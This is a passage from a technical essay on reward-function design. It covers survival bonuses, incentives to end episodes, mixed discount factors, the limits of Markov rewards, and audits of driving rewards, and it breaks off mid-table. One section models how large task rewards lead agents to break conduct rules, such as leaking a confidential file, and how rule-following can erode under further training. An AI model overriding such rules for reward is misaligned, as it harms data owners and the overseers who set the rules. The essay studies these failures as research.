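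By the end of training, the two methods performed about equally well in three of the four worlds, and the threshold method did better in the fourth, where the agent pushes a box out of its way. SFELLA's main advantage is therefore faster learning, in worlds with only a handful of tiles. SFELLA also depends on the units of measurement. A gain of 0.2 adds 0.18 and a loss of 0.2 subtracts 0.22, so at that size SFELLA is hardly loss-averse. If all the measurements are multiplied by ten, the same gain adds 1.10 and the same loss subtracts 6.39. The designer still has to choose how much worse losses are than gains, partly by choosing a unit.

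### What survival is worth before any bonus

All of these formulas treat survival as one more number to combine with the others. In reinforcement learning, survival can also determine how long the agent keeps receiving rewards. If a run ends when the robot is destroyed, the robot earns nothing afterwards, so the return already multiplies later rewards by survival, even if the formula doesn't include that step.

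Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. Let V be the value of continuing for ever. The agent receives 1 point now and faces the same prospect again one step later, so

V = 1 + 0.99V

which gives 0.01V = 1, or V = 100. Death is worth 0 because the rewards stop. The agent therefore treats its own death as a loss of 100 points, although the reward function doesn't mention death.

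A constant risk of death has the same effect as heavier discounting. If every step carries a 1% risk of death, we multiply the next step's value by the 0.99 chance of reaching it, as well as by the discount factor of 0.99. The equation becomes V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, and V falls to about 50.

Now suppose a designer who wants the agent to be careful adds a survival bonus of 1 point per step. Continuing is then worth 200. Before the change, the agent would accept a 1% risk of immediate death for any gain above 1 point, and now it requires more than 2. If the original point already covered everything that makes another step worthwhile, the bonus counts survival twice. A one-off penalty of 100 for dying has the same effect, because a bonus of 1 per step collected over T steps adds up to

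100 − 100 × 0.99ᵀ

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty of 100 discounted to the moment of death.

A settler's death can remove future rewards even though it doesn't end the agent's run. If the reward each year is the sum of every living settler's wellbeing, the death of someone who would have scored 7 a year for 20 years already lowers the total by 140 points, without discounting. A separate penalty for the death could count the same loss twice.

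### When ending the run pays

If each step instead gives a reward of −1, the value of continuing is V = −1 + 0.99V, or −100. Dying is worth 0, so the agent will choose to die unless the penalty for dying exceeds 100. If the agent has learned to finish its task in ten steps, continuing is worth about −9.6, and a penalty of 10 is enough. An agent early in training hasn't learned to finish, so a penalty large enough for a skilled agent may be far too small for a beginner.

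The same mistake is much worse when the reward counts other people's suffering. Suppose the designer measures hardship instead of wellbeing and subtracts 3 points a year for each living settler in pain. The death of a settler who would have been in pain for 20 years then raises the return by 60 points. To remove this incentive, the designer has to make the penalty for a death larger than the greatest total hardship penalty it could prevent, or score hardship so that being alive never counts for less than being dead.

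In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove that an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly will avoid any action that leads to certain death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1. If its rewards are all negative, it will take such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here subtracting enough to make them all negative reverses the agent's choice, because the implicit reward for being dead stays at 0.

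Martin and colleagues suggest that this could be a safety device, with an agent built to destroy itself once it is capable enough, though they acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous. They also prove that an idealised agent learning from its own experience comes to believe that its current path carries no risk of death, whatever the true risk, because it never observes its own death. Agents that train in a simulator can start again after a fatal run and learn from it.

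The effect shows up in much simpler systems. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) studied an agent that has to keep a pendulum upright at the lowest cost, in runs that end if the pendulum tips too far. This combination created a false solution in which the agent tips the pendulum over to avoid further costs. A penalty for ending the run or a bonus for staying upright can remove the problem. So can replacing each cost c with a reward of e⁻ᶜ, which is always between 0 and 1. This replacement needs no tuning, but it slowed the search for a good solution in a related test.

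Programs that learn a reward from an expert's demonstrations can acquire the same bias by accident. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such programs, many of these programs wrongly assign a value of 0 to the end of a run. In one pair of tests, the agent can either move between two states until time runs out or end the run early. Every reward is +1 in the first test and −1 in the second. A program biased towards long runs does well on the first and badly on the second, so using both tests distinguishes learning from a bias that happens to suit the task.

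*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in practice. Agents with positive learned rewards failed every task and carried on until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well where finishing the task was the only way to end a run. Where runs could end in other ways, they were shorter but agents succeeded less often than with rewards that could take either sign. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a fix in which the program learns a reward for the state after a run ends, instead of leaving it at 0.

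### Whether to add a survival bonus

Robotics researchers still routinely use survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to move, gives a constant positive reward at every step to discourage runs from ending early and to keep the total reward positive. Such a bonus doesn't necessarily count survival twice, because it may be needed to offset penalties. If penalties for jerky or wasteful movement total 0.8 points per step and useful movement earns 0.5, the robot loses 0.3 points with each step it continues, unless the designer adds a bonus to make up the difference.

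A bonus can easily be too large, though. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (*Learning to Locomote*, 2020) tried bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker and found that too large a bonus leads the agent to neglect the other parts of the reward. If walking adds little reward and risks a fall, the agent can reasonably stand still and collect 5 points per step. Before adding a bonus, the designer should work out how much reward an ordinary policy already gets by continuing, then add only the difference between that amount and the intended penalty for dying.

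### Discounting attributes at different rates

The discount factor helps set the value of survival, so a designer might want a separate one for each attribute. It seems reasonable to discount money, which can earn interest, while counting a death in year 15 as heavily as a death today. But with separate discount factors, the trade-off rate between money and deaths depends on when the agent makes the comparison.

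Suppose an agent values a life at $1 million when both the death and the spending happen in the current year. It discounts wealth by a factor of 0.95 a year but doesn't discount deaths. Seen from the start, a dollar in year 15 counts for about 46 cents, so saving a life that year justifies spending about $2.2 million of that year's money. The agent therefore plans to build a $1.5 million flood barrier in year 15 that will save one life. When year 15 arrives, the money is no longer discounted, so the agent again values a life at $1 million and, if it replans each year, cancels the barrier.

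*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which adding objectives with different discount factors turns out badly. At each step an agent either works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, or plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

| Plan | Value at the start |
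|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it again decides to play and put work off by another day. It therefore always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The theorem has three main requirements. The combined preferences should obey the usual axioms of expected utility, the agent should not change its mind about a plan merely because time has passed, and it should be indifferent between two prospects if they are equally good on each separate objective. The first and third requirements force the combined value to be a weighted sum of the separate values. But after one step, the value of future play is multiplied by 0.5 and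 the value of future work by 0.9. A single discount factor with fixed weights would have to equal both numbers, so the requirements conflict unless all the objectives share one discount factor.

Sharing one discount factor is the simplest solution. If the designer has good reasons to use different factors, Pitis proposes multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step. After one round of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent now keeps to its plan. The agent has to remember only one extra number per objective.

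In the settlement, this would save the flood barrier, but the agent would also keep applying the founders' discount rates for as long as it runs. The price of a life would keep rising, to about $4.7 million by year 30, whatever the people living there then thought. Pitis regards this as a strong argument against complete consistency over long periods and proposes letting the old weights fade gradually. In one example, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps towards playing only occasionally. With weights that never fade, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first step's standards. With slowly fading weights, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. This is worth only about 3% less by the first step's standards, and the agent still comes to act on its later preferences.

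## What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose the settlement's agent has one season's water to share between the east and west fields, and each side's harvest gets a score from 0 to 1. Sending all the water east scores (1, 0), and sending it all west scores (0, 1). Splitting it scores only (0.4, 0.4), because more of it soaks away in the canals. The split is Pareto-efficient among these three policies, since either alternative would reduce one side's score to 0.

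No choice of weights gives the split the highest score. If the east has weight w and the west has weight 1 − w, the three policies score w, 1 − w and 0.4, and one of the first two scores is always at least 0.5. On a graph of the two scores, the split lies below the straight line that joins the other two policies. *Scalar reward is not enough* points out that a Pareto front can have whole regions of policies like this, which no linear weights favour.

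The agent could also toss a coin and send all the water to the winning side. This averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the split on both attributes, but in every season one side harvests nothing.

| Policy | Average scores | Lower of the two averages | Average of each season's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All east | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| All west | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Split | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
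| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |

If the farmers store and share their grain, and the agent tosses a new coin every season, it is reasonable to value average harvests, and the coin toss is best. If a failed harvest means that one side goes hungry that winter, the designer should score each season separately, and the split is best. A weighted sum cannot express either view, because it gives the same result whether the designer averages the harvests before or after adding them. With equal weights, the coin toss scores 0.5, the same as sending all the water east.

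### Why a cleverer reward does not help

If no weighted sum of the attribute rewards reproduces a ranking of policies, then no other Markov reward does either, provided the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in the first theorem of *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The theorem applies to an environment with a separate reward for each attribute and a rule that ranks all policies by their expected returns on those attributes.

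Under any single Markov reward, the expected return of a coin toss between two policies is halfway between their expected returns. If "all east" and "all west" tie, the coin toss must tie with them. A designer who ranks policies by the lower of the two averages wants "all east" and "all west" to tie at 0 and the coin toss to beat them both, so no single Markov reward can express this ranking.

The general proof uses the same idea. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of each entry times its reward, so every expected return is a linear function of that list. The designer's ranking depends only on the attribute returns, so two policies that tie on every attribute must also have the same expected return under the single reward. A linear function with that property must be a weighted sum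 of the attribute returns.

Skalse and Abate compare this with the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the preferences of a group. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and the group's, follow the expected value of some utility function. He also assumed that if each person's expected utility is the same under two gambles, so is the group's. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. Replacing people with attributes and outcomes with complete runs gives something close to the theorem about rewards. Harsanyi's version doesn't cover that case directly, because it assumes a finite number of outcomes and considers every possible gamble on them. An agent may face infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the gambles.

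Farmers who care about each season reject Harsanyi's assumption about ties, because they prefer a guaranteed harvest of (0.5, 0.5) to a coin toss with the same averages. Farmers who care about the lower average accept that assumption but reject expected utility for the group, because they rank a coin toss above both of its possible results.

### Priority orders, minimums and thresholds

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules for ranking policies by their expected returns. A single Markov reward can reproduce each rule only in special cases where most of the rule has no effect.

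| Ranking rule | When a single reward can reproduce it |
|---|---|
| Strict priority order | Every other attribute is constant, or ranks policies in the same or exactly the opposite order as the first attribute that varies |
| Highest minimum | The same attribute is lowest under every policy |
| Most thresholds met | Every policy meets the same thresholds |
| Threshold on one attribute, then maximise another | Every policy meets the threshold, none goes above it, or both attributes rank policies the same way |

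For some purposes, a weighted sum can approximate a strict priority order closely enough. Suppose survival is the probability that everyone lives, wealth runs from 0 to 1, and survival has a million times the weight of wealth. The agent will then accept an extra risk of up to one in a million that someone dies to move the settlement from the lowest wealth to the highest. A strict priority order would forbid that trade however small the risk, so many designers would prefer the approximation. They need to know the range of each attribute to choose a large enough weight.

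### Making one chosen policy optimal

The theorem is about ranking all policies. A designer who only wants a particular policy to come first can give a reward of 0 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, and −1 otherwise. This works for any deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. In the irrigation example, this reward makes the split optimal.

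However, the designer must already know the best policy. That is easy with three ways to share out water, but for a 20-year run, the designer trains an agent in order to find it. The reward also does little to distinguish the other policies. Sending all the water east gets −1, and so does letting it all drain into the sea. Subramani, Williams and colleagues note in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that finding the optimal policy is sometimes infeasible in practice. In those cases, a reward that ranks imperfect policies correctly is more likely to be useful for training.

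Some goals don't specify a single deterministic policy. Suppose the settlement's carts may keep left on every road or right on every road. Skalse and Abate show that any Markov reward that makes both policies optimal also makes every mixture of them optimal, including keeping left on one road and right on the next. A Markov reward also can't make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

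### Adding running totals to the state

A more useful reply is to give the agent a richer state. Suppose the designer values the settlement's final wealth W by a concave utility function u(W), so that each extra dollar counts for less. At each step, the agent can receive the change in that utility:

reward at step t = u(Wₜ) − u(Wₜ₋₁)

Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, and the rewards over T steps add up to

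u(W_T) − u(W₀)

Starting wealth is fixed, so maximising the expected return also maximises the expected utility of final wealth. If utility u is the square root of wealth in millions of dollars, and wealth goes from $1 million to $4 million and then to $9 million, each step earns a reward of 1. With discounting, the designer has to divide the reward at step t by γᵗ⁻¹ to get the same total, so the state must include the time step.

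The agent needs to know its current wealth because the right choice can depend on it. Suppose it can take $5 million for certain or toss a coin for $11 million. With an empty treasury, the certain money adds 2.24 to utility and the coin toss adds an average of 1.66, so the agent should take the certain money. With $100 million in the treasury, the certain money adds 0.247 and the coin toss adds an average of 0.268, so the agent should gamble. A Markov reward that depends on the offer but not on the treasury cannot produce both choices. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov returns can rank all conceivable runs in the same order only if one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. In a particular environment, the state may contain enough information about the past for other functions to work.

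The same method solves the hungry farmers' problem. The designer records each side's harvest so far and rewards any rise in the lower of the two totals. Splitting the water then earns 0.4, while the other policies earn nothing. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the designer has changed the state by adding the totals to it.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* describes the general version, in which the reward is the change in the utility of the entire history. This reward can represent any utility function on runs, but it may require a complete memory of the history, which a real agent or observer may not have. Even a short summary of the history can greatly increase the number of states. If the designer records running totals for three attributes at 100 levels each, every original state becomes a million states.

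Running totals also don't help when a goal depends on averages over many runs. Suppose the designer wants at least 95 survivors on average and then as much wealth as possible. Growth fails with 90 survivors, so Balanced is better. But an agent that chooses Growth 40% of the time and Cautious 60% of the time averages 95.4 survivors and $44,000 per person, which meets the threshold and beats Balanced on wealth. Ten settlers die in 40% of runs. A designer who dislikes that result should apply the threshold to each run instead. The reward can then use a running count of deaths to penalise every run that falls short.

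Remembering the past also isn't enough for goals about what remains possible. Skalse and Abate give the example that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting state, whether or not it does. In the settlement, a similar rule might be never to eat so much seed grain that replanting becomes impossible. For any one environment, the designer can list the states from which recovery is impossible and penalise them. The list would be wrong in a different environment, and making it requires the kind of knowledge the agent was supposed to learn.

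Other ways to specify goals include logical formulas about runs and "reward machines", which switch between reward functions as a task moves through its stages. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying goals and found none that could both express most of what the others could and be optimised easily with current methods. Several of the practical options could each express some goal that the others could not.

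### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Only some goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one reward, contrary to the reward hypothesis, which holds that all can. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* defines a goal as a set of preferences over histories and over gambles on histories. It shows that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms, provided that the discount factor may vary from step to step.

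- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences never run in a circle.
- **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, it remains so when each is one possible result of otherwise identical gambles, and the same holds in reverse.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
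- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which guarantee a utility function for complete runs. The fifth lets the designer break that utility into rewards for single steps.

The goals that caused trouble each break at least one of the five axioms. The threshold on average survivors breaks independence because Balanced beats Growth, but the preference reverses when each is mixed with a 60% chance of Cautious. A strict priority for survival breaks continuity because no chance of death is small enough for extra wealth to balance it exactly. A typical concave utility of wealth breaks only the fifth axiom, since earning $100 million first can reverse a later preference. This is why adding a running total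 repairs the concave utility but not the threshold on the average.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) replaces the fifth axiom with a simpler one, memorylessness, under which the past never changes how a person ranks possible futures. The utility of a run is then the reward for its first step plus a multiple of the utility of the rest, and the multiple can differ from step to step. Getting an ordinary undiscounted sum requires a stronger axiom, additivity.

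This leaves room for one kind of caution about money without a running total. Let u(W) = 1 − e⁻ᵃᵂ, where W is the total earned and a is a positive number that sets how cautious the agent is. If the agent earns x now and W later, then

u(x + W) = (1 − e⁻ᵃˣ) + e⁻ᵃˣ × u(W)

The first part is a reward for the current step, and e⁻ᵃˣ multiplies everything afterwards. This works because the utility function makes an agent equally cautious about a given gamble no matter how rich it is. Skalse and Abate's result rules out this approach only for agents with a fixed discount factor.

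### Is one reward enough?

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. They imagined that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

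*Scalar reward is not enough* argues that lists of rewards are more general than single rewards, since a single reward is a list with one entry. This is mathematically true but doesn't settle much, because any preferences over lists that satisfy the five axioms also reduce to a single reward if the state contains enough information. As evidence from biology, the paper notes that food is worth more to a hungry animal, so there is no fixed exchange rate between food and water. A designer could still represent that with one reward by including hunger in the state.

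The paper's practical arguments are stronger. Even if a suitable single reward exists, somebody has to find it, and people's priorities may change afterwards. An agent that has learned about each attribute separately can adapt to new priorities much faster, because it doesn't have to relearn how its actions affect each one. It can also notice an unfamiliar trade-off and ask a person to decide. Another concern in the paper is that the pebble collector resembles the well-known thought experiment about a machine that uses up every available resource to make paperclips.

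### Values that cannot be compared

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions the first axiom, completeness. It discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice may likewise have no common scale.

Someone who cannot compare two options is not necessarily indifferent between them. The settler, for example, sees no way to rank nine lives against $60,000 per person. If the settler were indifferent, adding one dollar to the money would make the settler prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, the settler neither prefers one option nor values them equally. A reward function that scored the two options equally, and counted money at all, would make the agent choose the money once someone added a dollar.

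The agent can choose a plan without a precise exchange rate between values, though defenders of a single reward can fairly say that it has to do something and that any choice treats one option as good enough. The designer could have the agent find several plans that no other plan clearly beats, then let the settlers choose among them. A single reward can leave that choice to people only when the plans tie exactly.

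### Finite penalties and prohibitions

These limits matter a great deal when one of the attributes is obedience to a rule. Suppose an agent loses 50 points for sharing a confidential file. It will refuse to share the file for a task worth 40 points but share it for one worth 60. If the designer knows that no task is worth more than 100 points, a penalty of 101 will stop the agent from doing anything certain to leak the file. But the agent will still accept a 10% chance of a leak for a task worth 11 points, because the expected penalty is only 10.1. A penalty of 10,000 would make it refuse every task with more than a 1% risk of a leak, perhaps including most of the useful ones.

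Unlike a weighted sum, a prohibition removes the action from the agent's options, so the agent will not share the file however much sharing it would improve the score on other values. But someone has to identify the forbidden actions in advance and decide how large a risk of a leak makes an action forbidden.

Brennan and colleagues analyse the choice between fixed weights, learned trade-offs and prohibitions in a paper from November 2026. In their model, an agent can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. With fixed weights a and b, the probability that it chooses the task is

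1 / (1 + e^(bC − aT))

where T measures how valuable the task is and C how serious the breach would be. If a is above zero, raising T far enough pushes this probability as close to 1 as we like, whatever the rule.

A simulation of this used 144 situations, with both kinds of stakes ranging from 0.25 to 3. People never rewarded the task when C was 2 or more, but even the best fixed weights, 2.18 for a and 2.98 for b, led the agent to break the rule. When C is 2.5, those weights give a probability of breaking it of about 0.5% if T is 1, 29% if T is 3 and more than 99% if T is 6. Setting a to zero would remove the influence of the task's value, but the agent would then complete the task at most half the time, even in situations where people almost always wanted it to.

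### Learning the trade-off from experience

The learned policy in the model keeps a separate count for each situation. If people have rewarded the task in k out of n encounters, the probability of choosing it next time is

(α + k) / (α + β + n)

where α and β represent the agent's starting assumptions. With both set to 1, an agent that has met a situation 100 times and never seen the task rewarded will break the rule about 1% of the time. The value of the task doesn't appear in the formula, so offering more for it has no effect in a situation the agent already knows.

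The formula makes the share of the agent's copies that choose the task match how often people reward it, rather than having every copy do whatever people reward most often. This is the best strategy under the model's rules for survival, in which many copies face the same situation at once, those that choose the rewarded action multiply, and the rest disappear. If people reward the task 80% of the time, a population that always completes it will die out the first time they reward restraint. The population grows fastest if 20% of copies hold back. Each copy then earns a reward 68% of the time on average, compared with 80% if it always completed the task. Maximizing population growth seems a strange target for a designer who cares about how well each user is served.

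What the agent learns from people can also wear off. Suppose it has seen people reward following the rule 100 times in some situation, and then enters a training environment that rewards only finished tasks. Half the copies of the agent will break the rule after another 100 encounters with that situation, but someone who checks one copy at each encounter has a better than even chance of seeing a violation by the twelfth. An agent that gives much more weight to recent experience can change far sooner. In one version of the model, half the copies broke the rule within seven encounters, however much earlier experience they had.

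Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the simulated environment. Three networks learned to predict which action people would reward. When the task was worth twice as much as anything in training, two of them broke the rule only 8% and 9% of the time. The third broke it 43% of the time, even though it had an extra input marking the situations where people never rewarded the task. Other networks were trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method to repeat their own rewarded actions. They followed the rule when the task was worth no more than it had been in training. When it was worth twice as much, they chose the task 69% of the time if training had replayed their full history and 83% if it had not. Learning a trade-off is therefore not enough to stop a large reward from overriding a rule. What the network learns to do and how it generalises also matter.

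Brennan and colleagues point out that the learned policy can work from one score per action, as long as the scores can change separately in each situation, so the comparison does not show that an agent needs separate rewards. They object to using the same fixed weights everywhere.

### The cost of a mistaken prohibition

A designer can make the agent more reluctant to break a rule by raising β, which has the same effect as giving it β imaginary encounters in which people rewarded following the rule. A prohibition is the limit as β becomes infinite. The table shows results for 139 encounters with one situation, with α set to 1. The middle column assumes the designer is right and people never reward breaking the rule. The last column assumes they reward it 5% of the time, and gives the chance that a group of 100 copies survives.

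| Strength of the rule (β) | Average violations by one monitored copy, if the rule is right | Survival of 100 copies, if the rule is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.1% |
| Prohibition | 0 | 0.1% |

A very strong learned rule is therefore almost as safe as a prohibition when the designer is right, and does almost as much harm when the designer is wrong. With a prohibition and a 5% error rate, the population lasts 20 encounters on average. But if a single violation would shut down the whole deployment, only a prohibition guarantees that this won't happen. Brennan and colleagues recommend building in a prohibition where the designer is sure of the rule, and letting the agent learn where human judgements are uncertain or likely to change.

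The numbers for a mistaken prohibition depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the model, situations and rewards are independent from one round to the next, and their frequencies never change. All copies face the same verdict, and any copy that makes the unrewarded choice disappears. Most of the proofs assume an infinitely large population, though the survival figures in the table are for 100 copies. In practice, a company would rarely scrap a model for refusing one legitimate request. If cautious copies can survive such refusals, always following the rule can be the best strategy even when people occasionally reward breaking it.

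The model also assumes that people's verdicts are accurate and that agents cannot manipulate them. But people may reward the wrong behavior, and the agent will then learn the wrong trade-off. Every agent in the model must also either complete the task or refuse, whereas a real assistant that was unsure whether it could share a file could ask the file's owner. Asking would protect the file without making a doubtful rule permanent.

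## Checking a reward function before an agent is trained on it

A designer can catch some serious faults in a reward function without training anything, by imagining a few runs, calculating the return of each, and comparing the results with what people would want. Knox and colleagues did this for published driving reward functions, and most of them failed the check.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one that Knox and his colleagues found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they relied mostly on writing to the researchers.

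Their audit consists of eight checks. Four can show that a reward function is faulty. They test whether it contains unsafe reward shaping, ranks runs differently from people, tolerates too much risk, or has a loophole that agents learn to exploit. The other four cover warning signs: missing attributes, redundant attributes, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task. Only the check for loopholes needs a trained agent.

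### Ranking a crash against staying parked

The simplest check uses two runs that almost everyone would rank in the same order. Knox and colleagues chose one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which a car never leaves its parking space.

One of the rewards they checked came with the CARLA simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It takes away 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 points if a collision wrecks it. For a 1 km trip at up to 60 km/h, Knox and colleagues calculated these returns:

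| Trip | Return |
|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway | 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 |

By this calculation, wrecking the car lowers the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. An agent trained on this reward would set off even if it was certain to crash, though it wouldn't crash on purpose, since arriving safely scores twice as much.

Knox and colleagues could score nine of the ten rewards this way, because collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

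### Indifference points

The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly, but a correct ranking doesn't show how much risk a reward allows. To find out, the designer looks for the indifference point, which is the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

parked = p × success + (1 − p) × crash

Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) = (parked − crash) / (success − parked)

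Suppose a reward function gives a self-driving car 10 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −45 for crashing halfway. Driving then has a higher expected reward than staying parked if the car completes more than 45/10, or 4.5, trips per crash, which is a success rate of about 82%. Including the 5 km driven on the trip that ends in the crash, the reward favours driving if the car averages more than 50 km per crash.

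A reward of 10 per successful trip and a penalty of 45 per crash balance at one crash every 50 km, and few people would get into a car that crashed that often. If the designer wants at least 800,000 km per crash, that distance is 80,000 trip lengths, made up of 79,999.5 successful trips and the half trip that ends in the crash. The crash must then score −799,995, or about −800,000.

The strictest of the nine published rewards deducts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second and another 0.1 each time the car changes speed. A crash at v metres per second deducts a further 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points. A successful trip, which is only about 40 metres long, scores about −31. Staying parked until the two-minute limit scores −120, and crashing halfway scores about −2,342. (Knox and colleagues' appendix gives −515.71 for the crash, but their formula and their final result both imply −2,342.) With these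 scores, driving and staying parked are equally good on average when the car completes 25 successful trips per crash, or crashes once every 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how far a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US drives per police-reported crash. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager.

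To get these figures, Knox and colleagues ignored discounting and had to guess some trip lengths and speeds. The figures also depend on the time limit. If a parked car lost points for only one minute instead of two, the strictest reward would require about 3.2 km per crash. But no reasonable change to these assumptions is likely to close a 2,000-fold gap.

The same check is useful for the settlement. With equal weights on the fixed scales, where survival runs from 0 to 100 people, Growth scores 0.767, Balanced 0.69 and the death of everyone 0. An agent with this reward would be indifferent between Balanced and a gamble that gives Growth with probability 0.69/0.767, or about 90%, and otherwise kills everyone. It would therefore give up Balanced for Growth even at a 9% risk of killing the whole settlement. Someone who thought equal weights looked fair might change their mind on seeing that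 number.

### Would a larger penalty stop the agent from driving?

If a crash penalty is too small, making it much larger can prevent the agent from learning. If a crash scores −800,000, an agent that completes 99.9% of its trips without crashing still loses an average of about 790 points per trip. It scores better by staying parked, where it gets no practice at driving.

Knox and colleagues reply that such an agent has correctly learned that it isn't safe enough to drive. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. For the agent in the example, driving is worthwhile at any crash penalty below 9,990 points. The smaller penalties are temporary reward shaping, so the reward that defines the task doesn't change.

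I think this is the right answer in principle, since a reward lenient enough for a beginner poorly describes what anyone wants from a finished car. But Knox and colleagues left it to later work to show that agents can learn this way. The last stage looks especially hard because, at one crash in 80,000 trips, an agent would need an enormous number of trips to learn which of its behaviors cause crashes.

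### Later reviews of driving rewards

Later reviews suggest that practice has changed slowly. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many papers that set a single collision penalty by hand, so that a gentle bump is penalised as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine papers left out comfort, and two penalised hard braking, a penalty that could conflict with safety. Abouelazm and colleagues also repeat the earlier audit's warning that a car stuck behind an obstacle may lose more points by waiting than by driving into it.

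*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that driving rewards are still typically weighted sums. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, reports that distance from the lane centre, collisions and speed are still among the most common terms. Designers still choose the numbers by trial and error. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, uses 2 points for respecting traffic rules, 10 for unsafe behaviour and 50 for severe violations, which its designers chose "after empirical fine-tuning".

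Abouelazm and colleagues call for a standard framework for validating rewards. Checking a reward by hand is difficult partly because somebody has to think of the right runs to compare. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of this work with a model checker, a program that searches the possible behaviour of a simplified car and its reward for violations of a stated rule. The designer still has to think of the rules, one of which is that no part of the reward should increase once the situation is unsafe. When the program finds a violation, the designer can examine it and correct the reward before training starts.

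### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Knox and colleagues asked teams how they had designed their reward functions for driving. All eight teams that replied had started with a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or attributes by trial and error.

Knox and colleagues think it is fine to adjust a reward function after watching an agent train on it if the designer is tuning a shaping reward kept separate from the true one, or if the agent's behavior teaches the designer something new about what matters, such as that passengers hate late braking. Otherwise, the designer is changing the goal to suit a particular learner. The resulting reward function may be overfitted, meaning that it works well with the algorithm and training time used for tuning but badly with others. It also gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in any comparison that uses the same reward.

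Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They tested the risks of this practice in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

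Booth and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple algorithm, to train agents on 5,196 of these reward functions. They ranked the reward functions by how long the agents went without hunger, and repeated this with different settings. They then compared four algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts wrote. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

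| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
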